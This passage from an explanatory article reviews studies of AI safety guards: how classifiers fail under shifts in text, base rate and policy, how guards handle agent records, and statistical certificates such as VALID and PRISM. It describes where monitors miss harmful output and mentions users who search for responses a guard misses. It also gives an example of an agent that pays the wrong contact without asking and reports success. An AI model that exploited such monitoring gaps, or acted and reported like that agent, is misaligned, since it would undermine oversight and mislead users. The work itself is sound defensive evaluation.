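These large gains may have come simply from GPT-5.4 being a much more capable model than the three guards it was checking. A guard has only two verdicts, so predicting that it is wrong amounts to giving the opposite verdict. GPT-5.4 was therefore in effect acting as a second guard. The study doesn't report how well GPT-5.4 would have classified the texts by itself, so it is unclear whether seeing the first guard's verdict helped. The results also varied widely around the averages. With Qwen3Guard, the best version of GPT-5.4 beat simple trust on only 6 of the 13 datasets.

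The predictions may be more useful for deciding which verdicts need another check. Phi-4 and the other models that return a score can rank a guard's verdicts from most to least reliable. Using the best rankings, a company could keep the top 24% to 36% of verdicts, depending on the guard, with an error rate of at most 10% among those it kept. If it accepted an error rate of up to 15%, it could keep 38% to 52%. It would have to send the rest to a stronger guard, or to staff if its privacy rules allow it.

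A small neural network that used only embeddings of the texts ranked nearly as well as Phi-4. Some companies can't store embeddings, because the text might be reconstructed from them. For these companies, the team tried a coarser, deliberately noisy version of the embeddings, but at a 10% error rate it kept under 2% of verdicts for two of the guards.

Faulkner and colleagues warn against treating the scores as real probabilities. Even for the best combination of guard and model, the predicted chance of being right differed from the actual accuracy by about 21 points on average. A company therefore can't use the scores to estimate its guard's accuracy by averaging them, or to tell where to set the cut-off for a 10% error rate. The study found its cut-offs using the test data's labels, and a company that can't read its customers' messages has no such labels.

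## What happens when responses differ from the text a guard was trained on?

A company that can read its chatbot's responses can have people label a sample and count the guard's mistakes. It will often find more than the guard made on its test set. A leave-one-dataset-out test gives some warning of this, but only for kinds of text that the developer already has. Three things can change between the test and real use:

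| What changes | Example at the tax company | What the guard needs |
|---|---|---|
| The text | A new model answers in bullet points instead of paragraphs | Labelled examples of the new text |
| The base rate | Just before the filing deadline, customers ask about little except tax, so fewer responses are out-of-domain | Corrected scores or a new threshold |
| What counts as a violation | The company decides that the chatbot may no longer name specific investments | New labels or a new policy |

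If only the base rate changes, the company can correct the guard's scores without retraining it. The odds of a probability *p* are *p* / (1 − *p*). When the base rate moves from *b* to *b*′, the corrected odds are

new odds = old odds × [*b*′ / (1 − *b*′)] / [*b* / (1 − *b*)].

This assumes that the old scores were accurate probabilities and that the responses within each class look the same as before.

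*MindGuard* (Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard for mental-health chatbots that judges users' messages rather than responses. About 38% of its training messages were unsafe, compared with 3.7% of its test messages. By the formula, the odds that a message is unsafe must be divided by about 16, so a score of 50% in training corresponds to about 6% in the test.

MindGuard also defines violations more narrowly than general-purpose guards, which tend to react to any mention of self-harm. Psychologists helped write its definitions, under which a message is unsafe only if it suggests imminent risk to the user or someone else. "I'm drowning in work" is safe, and so is an account of a past trauma with no sign of current danger.

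Farinhas and colleagues compared guards at thresholds where each caught 90% of the unsafe messages. The larger MindGuard wrongly flagged 3.1% of safe messages and Llama Guard 3 flagged 6.6%, even though the team had put the new categories into Llama Guard's instructions. If 3.7% of messages are unsafe, about 53% of the messages MindGuard flags would be unsafe, compared with 34% for Llama Guard. But the test contained only about 42 unsafe messages. Psychologists wrote them while playing patients, including some deliberately high-risk ones, so the proportion of unsafe messages among real users may be different.

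### From Reddit posts to chatbot answers

All three changes affected the self-harm detector that Zhang and Ren studied at IBM. Its 40,000 examples came from two Reddit forums. Posts from SuicideWatch counted as self-harm and posts from a forum for teenagers counted as harmless, whatever the post said. An older language model, BERT, turned each post into embeddings, and a small neural network classified them. The team used 80% of the posts for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing.

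It then tested the detector on two internal collections. One had 20,000 logged prompts and responses, and the other had 6,000 records, each with a question, some context and a model's answer. Both contained only examples that all five labellers had classified the same way.

| Text | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out Reddit posts | 98.13% | 96.03% | 1.77% |
| Logged prompts and responses | 30.19% | 35.96% | 0.37% |
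| Model answers | 12.66% | 62.50% | 1.15% |

The study also reports an F1 of 16.42% for the logs, but the precision and recall in the table give 32.8%. The reported figure is about half of that, so the calculation probably left out the factor of 2 in the F1 formula.

Zhang and Ren don't say how many examples of self-harm the two collections contained, but their percentages work out to about 89 in the logs and 16 among the answers. The detector caught 32 of the 89 and 10 of the 16. With so few examples, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 46% on the logs and from 39% to 82% on the answers. Recall was clearly worse on both than on Reddit, but the detector may not actually be better on answers than on logs.

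It did even worse on the other parts of the 6,000 records, catching about one in eight of the self-harm questions and none of the self-harm contexts. The result for contexts is strange because one of the study's example contexts is word for word the same as a Reddit post in its examples of training data.

### How much of the fall comes from the base rate?

About 49% of the held-out Reddit posts were about self-harm, compared with 0.45% of the logs and 0.27% of the answers. Even a detector that made errors at exactly the same rates as on Reddit would have had much lower precision on the new text:

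| | Logs | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Precision with the error rates from Reddit | 19.5% | 12.7% |
| Actual precision | 30.2% | 12.7% |

The change in base rate is therefore enough to explain the whole fall in precision. Precision on the logs was higher than the Reddit error rates would predict, because the false positive rate fell to about a fifth of its old value. Much of the logged text was probably about subjects like programming, which are easy to tell apart from SuicideWatch posts.

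The detector missed 57 of the 89 log entries about self-harm, which was a more serious failure than its false alarms. It wrongly flagged only 74 of the 19,911 harmless entries, or about 1 in 270, although Zhang and Ren describe guards like this as almost unusable because they refuse too much. If recall had stayed at 96%, the same 74 false alarms would have given a precision of 54%.

The base rate can't explain the missed entries, because recall depends only on the examples that should be blocked. The cause must be a difference in either the text or the definition of the label. The Reddit labels came from the forum where each post appeared, whereas people labelled the log entries by whether they promoted, encouraged or depicted self-harm, which the study defined to include eating disorders. If few SuicideWatch posts were about eating disorders, the detector could have missed entries about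 them regardless of wording.

People also disagree about what counts as self-harm. One ToxicChat prompt, from a user who wants to encourage his wife to reach 600 pounds, is labelled self-harm. Zhang and Ren call this an annotation error, although their definition covers any deliberate behaviour that physically harms oneself. Their detectors had high accuracy but low precision and recall on ToxicChat, and some of those mistakes may reflect such disagreements.

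### Is machine writing to blame?

Zhang and Ren offer two explanations for the detector's poor performance. The first is that language models write differently from people. To test this, they had T5, a small language model, paraphrase the held-out Reddit posts, then ran the detector on the paraphrases. Recall fell from 96.03% to 69.85%, so the detector missed about 500 more posts. The false positive rate barely changed, rising from 1.77% to 1.87%.

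They argue that the paraphrases kept the original meaning, since more than 98% of them had a cosine similarity above 0.8 to the original. But the two paraphrases they print both drop whole sentences. In one, the writer of a despairing post no longer says that they feel alone and want company, and the detector stops flagging it, although its similarity to the original is still 0.91. In the other, a harmless post about watching streamers loses its opening and gains a remark about "just disappearing", and the detector starts flagging it.

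The detector may therefore have missed posts because the paraphrases left out the evidence. A fairer test would delete the sentences containing that evidence from the original posts and leave the rest unchanged. If recall fell just as far, machine writing wouldn't be the cause. The paraphrases are also first-person posts by unhappy teenagers and adults, so they have little in common with a chatbot's answers.

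*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) provides better evidence that the source of a response matters. It tested guards on several language models' responses to adversarial prompts. The same guard's F1 and calibration (how well its confidence matched its accuracy) both varied considerably with the model that wrote the response. Because calibration varied, a threshold that suits one chatbot may not suit another.

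The study suggests that guards generalise better when their training responses come from several models. WildGuard's training responses came from a varied mix of models, while Llama Guard's came from Meta's own. But these guards also differ in their labels and amount of training data. Some models may also give more ambiguous answers than others, which would make their responses harder for any guard to classify.

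### Retraining on the guard's own false alarms

The second explanation is that people use chatbots for far more subjects than the two forums covered. To address this, Zhang and Ren added some of the detector's mistakes to its training data:

1. They ran the original detector on the logs and had people check everything it flagged.
2. They removed duplicates from the false alarms and chose a varied selection.
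3. They gave these a third label, "neutral", alongside the SuicideWatch and teenagers' posts.
4. They trained a new detector on 40,000 examples, balanced across the three classes. In use, it counts both harmless classes as "not self-harm".

They also trained a version with only two classes, SuicideWatch posts and false alarms, leaving out the teenagers' posts. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

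| Detector | Caught, out of 89 | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32 | 74 | 30.19% | 35.96% |
| Three classes | 83 | 18 | 82.18% | 93.26% |
| Two classes | 85 | 28 | 75.22% | 95.51% |

This is a large improvement, but the test may have been contaminated. The false alarms used for training and the 20,000 test entries came from the same collection of logs, and Zhang and Ren don't say that they kept the test entries out of training. Three equal classes would require about 13,000 false alarms, which would take about 3.6 million entries to find at the rate in the test logs. They therefore probably searched far more than the test entries, but the search could have included them. If it did, the new detectors may have learned the correct verdict on many of the 74 original false alarms.

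This kind of contamination wouldn't explain the better recall, though, because none of the false alarms were about self-harm. Adding harmless examples usually makes a detector flag less, but these detectors caught more than twice as many cases. The false alarms may have worked like near misses, because to separate them from SuicideWatch posts, the detector had to learn more than the difference between a desperate post and ordinary teenage chat. Alternatively, some correctly flagged entries may also have got into the training data, but the study doesn't report this.

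The results on model answers are less informative. Both new detectors had a recall of 100%, but their figures imply only 6 positive answers, compared with 16 in the first test. The data or labels must have changed in between, unless the tables contain an error. Even if the new detectors did catch all 6, their true recall could plausibly be as low as 61%. (The accuracy printed for the three-class detector, 88.82%, is probably a misprint for 99.82%, because it made only about 11 mistakes on 6,000 answers.)

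A company that wants to retrain its guard this way should set aside its test responses before it collects false alarms, and remove near-copies of those responses from the training data. It should also test on responses from a later period, since the subjects may have changed again. People also need to label some of the responses the guard allowed, because a company that reviews only alarms will never see mistakes like the 57 entries the original detector missed.

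### From short chats to records of actions

The text changes much more when a chatbot becomes an agent, a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as email, search and payments. A guard may then have to read a record of everything the agent did and what each tool returned. *AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send 200 yuan to Zhang Wei. Three contacts have that name, and the agent picks the coworker without asking. The agent's final message just reports a successful payment, so a guard that reads only that message won't detect the problem.

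*AgentDoG* tested guards on ATBench, a set of 500 such records with an average of about nine turns. A record counts as unsafe if any step is unsafe, and exactly half of the records are unsafe. The false positive rates below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Model | Type | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 27B | Guard | 2.8% | 0.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Guard | 6.8% | 0% |
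| Qwen3Guard | Guard | 10.8% | 0% |
| PolyGuard | Guard | 87.6% | 40% |
| ShieldAgent | Guard for agents | 58.4% | 6% |
| AgentDoG 4B | Guard for agents | 95.6% | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | General model | 28.0% | 2% |
| Qwen3-235B | General model | 69.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | General model | 97.6% | 18% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | General model | 99.2% | 100% |

Llama Guard 3 was right about 53% of the time, barely better than a guard that allows everything. ShieldGemma couldn't fit whole records into its input, so it had to be tested by a different method. The best general models did much better than most of the guards, but among the other general models, QwQ missed most of the unsafe records and Llama-3.1 flagged everything.

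The Shanghai team thinks the guards failed because their developers had trained them on single prompts and short conversations. It thinks general models did better because they follow instructions well, which lets them apply a new definition of the task. Length alone probably isn't the problem. *GuardSet-X* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested guards on text about code and cybersecurity, and nearly all of them did better on conversations than on single statements or requests.

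The definition of a violation has also changed. Paying the wrong Zhang Wei isn't hateful, violent or criminal, so a guard that checks for such content may allow the record even if it processes the text correctly. The test can't separate this effect from that of unfamiliar text. Fine-tuning on agent records raised the recall of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model behind AgentDoG from 52.8% to 95.6% and its precision from 64.1% to 90.5%, but the training examples combined the new format with the new definition, so these gains don't show how much each contributed.

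Some of the models had an advantage on ATBench. GPT-5.2, QwQ and two other general models produced its first labels. People then reviewed all 227 records on which the four disagreed, but only a fifth of the other 273. QwQ still had low recall, which suggests that producing some of the labels didn't guarantee a good score. The same process generated the synthetic records in AgentDoG's training data and in ATBench, though with different tools.

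Results on two collections from other researchers are therefore more useful. On ASSE-Safety, the 4-billion-parameter AgentDoG caught 77.3% of unsafe records, well below its score on ATBench, while Llama Guard 3 caught 24.7% and Qwen3Guard 15.8%. On R-Judge, the three guards caught 98.0%, 46.4% and 5.5%, respectively. The ordinary guards' low recall is thus not limited to ATBench.

AgentDoG would also produce many false alarms in ordinary use. If 1% of an agent's records were unsafe and AgentDoG made errors at the same rates as on ATBench, only about 9% of the records it flagged would be unsafe. For GPT-5.2, the share would be about 5%.

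### From general to specialist language

Responses can also have a familiar format but contain unfamiliar terms. In finance, a "haircut" is a reduction that a lender makes to an asset's value to allow for risk. Choi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for ways to hide large haircuts. A guard that doesn't connect the word with finance may not recognise that the user is asking for help misleading investors. Guards can also wrongly block harmless text, as Anthropic's did with many graduate-level chemistry questions.

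The next table shows F1 scores from Choi and colleagues for responses about finance, medicine and law, and the average on five public tests of responses.

| Guard | Finance | Medicine | Law | Public tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 1.3 | 20.7 | 9.8 | 58.0 |
| Llama Guard (2023) | 58.8 | 23.7 | 44.8 | 57.7 |
| WildGuard | 82.4 | 62.8 | 83.1 | 78.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 87.6 | 81.9 | 80.4 | 66.8 |
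| ExpGuard | 96.7 | 86.2 | 92.4 | 78.5 |

ShieldGemma scored much lower on specialist text than on the public tests, but Llama Guard 3 scored higher on all three specialist subjects. F1 also depends on the base rate and difficulty of each test, so these differences don't measure the effect of specialist language alone. Still, a guard's average on public tests is a poor guide to how it will do in a particular field. For example, WildGuard and ExpGuard had almost the same score on the public tests but differed by 23 points on medicine.

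ExpGuard's lead on responses probably doesn't come from its specialist training data, because it classified responses almost as well without that data. It may lead because the training and test responses came from the same process, in which one language model complied with requests and another wrote the refusals. ExpGuard could have learned to recognise the two models' styles.

Some of the labels also depend on a particular policy. One example labelled harmful explains arbitrage betting, which means placing bets with several bookmakers to profit whatever the outcome. Choi and colleagues note that this isn't always illegal but that many betting sites forbid it. A guard that allows the explanation may recognize arbitrage betting but apply a more permissive policy. No specialist checked the medical and legal labels.

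Policies in different fields can also define what seems to be the same violation differently. Kang and colleagues note that a privacy breach means something different on social media than in a human resources department. They collected over 1,000 rules from more than 150 policy documents and generated examples that broke or followed them. The examples were statements, requests and conversations, so the results aren't for responses alone. Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 83.5 on cybersecurity, 58.5 on finance and 5.3 on rules from the EU's AI Act. IBM's smaller Granite Guardian scored 85.0, 90.4 and 67.9 on the same three.

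A newer version of a guard can be worse in one category even if it's better on average. Across 23 kinds of violation from Instagram's policies, the average F1 of Meta's guards rose from 29.4 for the first Llama Guard to 60.5 for Llama Guard 4. But on hate speech, F1 fell from 77.7 for Llama Guard 3 to 73.4 for Llama Guard 4. A company that upgrades its guard should repeat its own tests for each category, even if its chatbot and policy haven't changed.

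## Can a guard come with a guarantee about responses nobody has tested?

A company can repeat its tests after every upgrade, but the results apply only to traffic like the test data. Suppose the tax chatbot answers 3,000 randomly chosen prompts without writing a love poem. By the rule of three, fewer than 0.1% of prompts from the same source would get a poem, with 95% confidence. This doesn't limit how often any particular prompt gets one. One odd wording might produce a poem every time, and if a user finds and shares it, the overall rate could rise far above 0.1%. The company can't test every prompt, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of 20 tokens.

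A limit that holds for every prompt has to follow from how the guard works. Emde and colleagues designed their response guard to provide such a limit.

### Two certificates

In this framework, the deployer first decides which out-of-domain responses to prevent. These form the forbidden set, *F*. Let *M*(*y*|*x*) be the probability that the chatbot and its guard together deliver exactly the response *y* to the prompt *x*.

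- An **atomic certificate** covers one response. It states that *M*(*y*|*x*) ≤ *ε*ᵧ for every possible prompt *x*.
- A **domain certificate** covers the whole forbidden set. It states that *M*(*y*|*x*) ≤ *ε* for every prompt *x* and every response *y* in *F*.

The domain certificate is therefore only as strong as the weakest atomic certificate in the set. A chatbot without a guard has no useful certificate, because for any given response, some prompt might make the chatbot almost certain to produce it.

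Emde and colleagues illustrate what value of *ε* a company might want with a system that handles 10 requests per second, or about 315 million a year. With *ε* = 10⁻⁹, a given forbidden response should appear less than once a year on average, even if every user is trying to get it.

### Accepting or rejecting a response

The guard relies on a small guide model, *G*, trained only on in-domain text and never shown the prompt. *L* is the large model that writes the chatbot's responses. The algorithm, called VALID, has four steps:

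1. *L* writes a response *y* of *N* tokens to the prompt *x*.
2. The guard calculates *L*(*y*|*x*), the probability of this response under the large model, and *G*(*y*), its probability under the guide.
3. The guard accepts the response if log₂(*L*(*y*|*x*) / *G*(*y*)) ≤ *kN*, where *k* is a threshold that the developer chooses.
4. If the guard rejects the response, *L* writes another. After *T* rejections, the chatbot declines to answer.

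*L*(*y*|*x*) / *G*(*y*) is a likelihood ratio, which compares how well two models predict the same text. Neyman and Pearson proved in 1933 that when a text must come from one of two known distributions, no other test with the same false positive rate catches more bad texts than a test based on their likelihood ratio. This doesn't make VALID the best possible guard, because *L* and *G* aren't the exact distributions of bad and good responses. But the ratio still has an advantage over *G*(*y*) alone. A rare surname in a tax answer makes the answer less probable under both models, so much of its effect cancels out.

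The limit is *kN* rather than a fixed number because the ratio grows with length. In an example from Emde and colleagues, *L* gives every token a probability of 0.1, while *G* gives 0.05 to tokens in good responses and 0.01 to tokens in bad ones. A good response of 10 tokens has a ratio of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and a bad response of 2 tokens has 10² = 100. Any fixed limit that rejected the bad response would also reject the good one. The ratios per token are 2 and 10, which are easy to separate.

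### Why the prompt drops out

The guarantee takes three lines to derive. If the guard accepts *y*, rearranging the condition in step 3 gives

*L*(*y*|*x*) ≤ 2^(*kN*) · *G*(*y*).

On each attempt, the chance that the chatbot writes *y* is *L*(*y*|*x*), and there are at most *T* attempts. Adding them up gives

*M*(*y*|*x*) ≤ 2^(*kN*) · *T* · *G*(*y*).

If the guard rejects *y* for this prompt, the user never sees it, so *M*(*y*|*x*) = 0 and the inequality still holds. The right-hand side doesn't contain *x*, so the limit is the same for every prompt, including prompts nobody has thought of.

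Oddly, this means the guard rejects a particular love poem when the prompt makes the chatbot very likely to write it, because the ratio is then large. The guard accepts the poem only when the prompt makes the chatbot very unlikely to write it.

Suppose the response has 20 tokens, *k* = 5 and *T* = 1. The bound then depends on the average probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that the guide gives to each token:

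| Average token probability under *G* | *G*(*y*) | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2⁻⁸ (1 in 256) | 2⁻¹⁶⁰ | 2⁻⁶⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 2⁻⁶ (1 in 64) | 2⁻¹²⁰ | 2⁻²⁰, or about 10⁻⁶ |
| 2⁻⁵ (1 in 32) | 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | 1 |
| 2⁻⁴ (1 in 16) | 2⁻⁸⁰ | 2²⁰, or about a million |

No probability exceeds 1, so the bounds in the last two rows restrict nothing. This is desirable for good responses, which the guard should leave the chatbot free to write, but it also means there is no guarantee against a forbidden response that sounds like tax advice. The gap between the bounds widens as responses get longer. With 40 tokens, the bound in the first row falls to 2⁻¹²⁰ and the bound in the last row rises to 2⁴⁰.

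### Results on medical questions

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare, computer science news and medical question answering. In the medical test, *L* was Llama-3-8B and *G* had 184 million parameters. The forbidden responses were answers to general-knowledge questions, such as geography questions.

They first set *k* so that the guard rejected 10% of in-domain samples. In all three tests, 95% of the out-of-domain samples then had bounds below 10⁻¹⁰. The other 5% had weaker bounds, and the weakest bound determines the domain certificate. When they instead chose *k* to get a domain certificate of 10⁻⁵ on the medical task, the guard rejected 15% of good answers.

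They also measured how much the guard lowered the score on PubMedQA, a test of questions about medical research. They counted a question as correct only if *L* picked the right option (yes, no or maybe) and the guard accepted the dataset's full written answer.

| Domain certificate | PubMedQA score |
|---|---|
| None | 73.4% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 66.7% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 47.7% |

At 10⁻¹⁰, the guard rejected the written answer to about a third of the questions that the model got right. The test doesn't show how often the guard would accept answers that the chatbot wrote itself.

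Results were much worse on medical and related questions from MMLU, the broad exam-style test. The score was 37.1% with a certificate of 1, which sets no limit, and 14.1% with 10⁻¹⁰. With a looser threshold, it was 65%. The guide was trained on PubMedQA, and the guard rejected many MMLU answers that were in-domain but unlike anything in that dataset (out-of-distribution). The guarantee limits only bad responses, so it doesn't protect against rejecting good ones.

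Giving the chatbot five attempts at each question roughly halved the share of good questions that went unanswered at most thresholds, and loosened the bound only fivefold. If each attempt had an independent 15% chance of rejection, all five would fail for fewer than 1 in 10,000 questions. The actual improvement was much smaller, which suggests that the guard tends to reject the same questions repeatedly.

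### What data the guide needs

The medical guide was trained on about 200,000 question-answer pairs, and then on responses that *L* generated to PubMedQA questions. Nobody had to label individual responses as good or bad, but the whole collection had to be in-domain. If the tax company's archive contained love poems, the guide would learn to give poems a higher probability, which would weaken the bounds on them.

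As with the distance-based guards, the training needed no out-of-domain examples, though it used far more in-domain text. The company needs out-of-domain examples only to choose *k* and calculate the domain certificate.

Fewer training pairs might be enough. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models*, retrained the medical guide on smaller samples. On responses written by Llama, its AUC was 0.948 with 5,000 pairs and 0.966 with 15,000, compared with 0.959 for the original guide, which was trained on 200,000. But a guide that separates good responses from bad ones well can still give weak certificates.

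### What the guarantee leaves out

The bound for each exact string is mathematically proven, but it gives much weaker protection than it sounds, because a user who wants a love poem will be happy with any of the many strings that are love poems.

In the example of 315 million requests a year, a bound of 10⁻⁹ limits each forbidden response to about 0.3 appearances a year. A set of 1,000 such responses could still appear up to 315 times a year in total, and real forbidden sets are vastly larger. If a 20-token love poem has 8 plausible choices for each token, there are 8²⁰ = 2⁶⁰ possible poems. If each has a bound of 2⁻⁶⁰, the bounds add up to 1, so the chatbot could write a love poem every time without violating any certificate.

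Bounding the total would require knowing how much probability the guide gives to all forbidden responses together. With *k* = 5 and 20 tokens, limiting the total to 1 in 100,000 would require the guide itself to write a forbidden response less than once in about 10³⁵ attempts, which nobody could check by sampling. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they can't calculate the total, and certify the worst single response instead.

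They also can't list every forbidden response, so they calculate the domain certificate on a finite sample. A response outside the sample may have a weaker bound than any response in it. Their medical sample left out some difficult cases. They removed answers that weren't clearly out-of-domain, such as "10 million people every year", and focused on responses of at least 10 tokens.

A word list is a much simpler guard that has a similar guarantee. If it blocks every response that contains "sonnet", those responses have a probability of exactly 0 after any prompt, because the prompt can't change what the guard does with a string it blocks. VALID's bound holds for the same reason. VALID should cover many more bad responses than a word list, but how many depends on the probability that the guide assigns to text unlike its training data, which a company can only find out by testing.

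The guide's narrow view causes two other problems. It doesn't take context into account, so it can't tell when the same words are good tax advice but bad shower advice. It also contains little knowledge of the world, and Emde and colleagues expect that it often can't distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. A certified medical chatbot may therefore still give wrong medical answers.

### A guide that has read more

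Zhang and colleagues tried to fix the last problem by starting from a pretrained language model, Llama-3.2-1B. This model gives fairly high probabilities to fluent text on any subject, so they fine-tuned it on 20,000 medical answers and about 20,000 answers on other subjects. Their method, PRISM, needs a tenth as many in-domain examples as the original guide, but it also needs out-of-domain examples, which the original did not.

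Two versions worked best. PRISM-GA learns to raise the probability of medical answers and lower that of all others. PRISM-BC replaces the guide's probability with a classifier's score. The bound still holds, because its derivation only requires a positive number that doesn't depend on the prompt.

The first two columns of the table show results on responses written by Llama-3-8B. The other columns show certified scores on PubMedQA, where the model without a guard scored 72.5%.

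| Guard | Medical answers rejected | Other answers rejected | Certified at 10⁻⁵ | Certified at 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VALID | 9.4% | 90.5% | 31.8% | 0.4% |
| PRISM-GA | 3.1% | 97.6% | 65.5% | 45.1% |
| PRISM-BC | 8.6% | 98.5% | 72.4% | 72.4% |

VALID's certified scores are far below the 66.7% and 47.7% in the original study, although Zhang and colleagues used the guide that the original team had released. They don't explain the difference, but one likely reason is that they used a different sample of forbidden responses, including real ChatGPT conversations. The worst response in the sample determines the certificate, so a few hard examples can make the company choose a much stricter *k*. On another collection of real chatbot conversations, VALID had to reject over half of the good medical answers to get any domain certificate below 1. A certificate calculated on one sample is therefore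 weak evidence about another.

PRISM-BC may have succeeded partly by learning to reject machine-written text. ChatGPT or a Llama model wrote around 70% of its out-of-domain training examples, while its medical examples came from PubMedQA, whose answers are taken from research papers. The classifier wrongly rejected only 0.1% of PubMedQA's answers but 8.6% of medical answers written by Llama. VALID's false rejection rate also rose, from 2.7% to 9.4%, so Llama's answers may simply have been harder to classify. PRISM-BC also had an F1 of 0.994 on two collections of conversations absent from its training data, but chatbots wrote those responses too.

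To test whether a guide could recognise false statements, the team had Llama write convincing explanations for wrong answers to PubMedQA questions. VALID had an AUC of 0.80, the pretrained model without fine-tuning 0.84 and PRISM-BC 0.92. A pretrained guide seems to help, though the style of these explanations could also have made them easier to detect. In another test, PRISM-BC rejected all 100 arithmetic problems disguised as medical stories without rejecting any good answers. VALID rejected 86 of the problems and 17% of the good answers. However, some of the problems were dosage calculations, which a medical chatbot might reasonably be expected to answer.

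PRISM-GA's certificates also show that a smaller bound is not always more useful. On the responses written by Llama, its bounds were typically about 10⁸⁵⁴⁵ times lower than the probability of the same response without a guard. The training method keeps lowering the probability of out-of-domain examples, without a lower limit. Bounds this small are no more useful to a company than a bound of 10⁻²⁰, and PRISM still does not take the prompt into account.

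### Guarantees that rest on future traffic

Statistical methods can bound how often a guard makes mistakes overall, including on responses that share no wording with the test examples. These bounds depend on an assumption about where future responses come from.

Conformal risk control is one such method. To limit the share of bad responses that its guard misses to *α*, the tax company collects *n* labelled bad responses and raises the blocking threshold as far as it can while keeping

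(missed responses + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ *α*.

With 500 bad responses and a limit of 5%, the guard may miss up to 24 of them. The chance that it misses the next bad response is then at most 5%, averaged over all the samples the company might have collected. For the company to be 95% confident that its particular guard has a miss rate below 5%, a guard with a fixed threshold may miss only 16 of the 500.

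As *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) explains, the first guarantee requires the labelled examples and the new one to be exchangeable. Their order must carry no information, so the next bad response is as likely to be the hardest of the 501 as any of the other 500. A user who searches for responses the guard misses violates this assumption, and a new chatbot model can violate it too. *C-SafeGen* (2026) applies conformal methods to a guard that checks each claim in a response as the model writes it, but its bounds depend on the same kind of assumption.

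Many prompted guards return only "block" or "allow", so a company has no threshold to adjust. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, choose among instructions instead. They study guards on user prompts, and their simpler method works like this:

1. A language model writes a set of candidate instructions, using only training data.
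2. The developer tests each one on separate labelled attacks and calculates an upper limit on its miss rate.
3. The developer discards every instruction whose limit is above the target.
4. Of those left, the developer picks the one that lets through the most harmless prompts.

Testing more instructions makes it more likely that one passes by luck, so each needs stronger evidence. To certify a miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence, a single instruction has to catch 299 attacks without a miss. With 20 candidates, each has to catch 597. The selected instructions stayed within their targets on new examples from four datasets. Those examples came from the same sources as the certification examples, so the result confirms the calculation but doesn't show whether the guarantee holds under distribution shift.

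In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) derive a bound on a response guard's error on new examples without setting aside any labelled data. They fine-tune an existing guard using very few adjustable numbers, then compress those numbers. A change that takes only a few bits to describe can't store the correct verdicts for thousands of examples, so a low training error is good evidence that the guard will do well on new ones.

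In one configuration for Llama Guard 3, their method shortened the description from 576 bits to 80. Suppose the guard misclassifies 10% of 10,000 training examples. Their formula then gives 95% confidence that its true error rate is at most about 21% with the longer description and 14% with the shorter one.

This bound covers all errors together, so, like accuracy, it is a poor guide when bad responses are rare. The bound also fails if the original guard was trained on the examples used to certify it, as can happen through benchmark contamination. Lamb and colleagues also list conditions that must stay fixed, namely the chatbot's weights, its system prompt, the way it picks words and the mix of prompts it receives. A change in any of these can require a new calculation.

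*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) bounds the chance of any harmful response to a single prompt by sampling a model's responses to that prompt. VALID's bound covers every prompt, but only for one wording of a response. Neither method provides the bound a company would like, which would cover every harmful wording and every prompt at once.

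*Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes statistical certification for AI regulation, says that a certified failure rate is no longer valid once conditions differ materially from those tested. It also says that text is harder to certify than sensor readings because small changes in wording don't behave like random noise in an image.

VALID's bounds for individual strings still hold if the users change, or even if the chatbot switches to a new model, because they depend only on the guide, *k* and *T*. But if the new model words its tax answers differently, the guard may start rejecting them.
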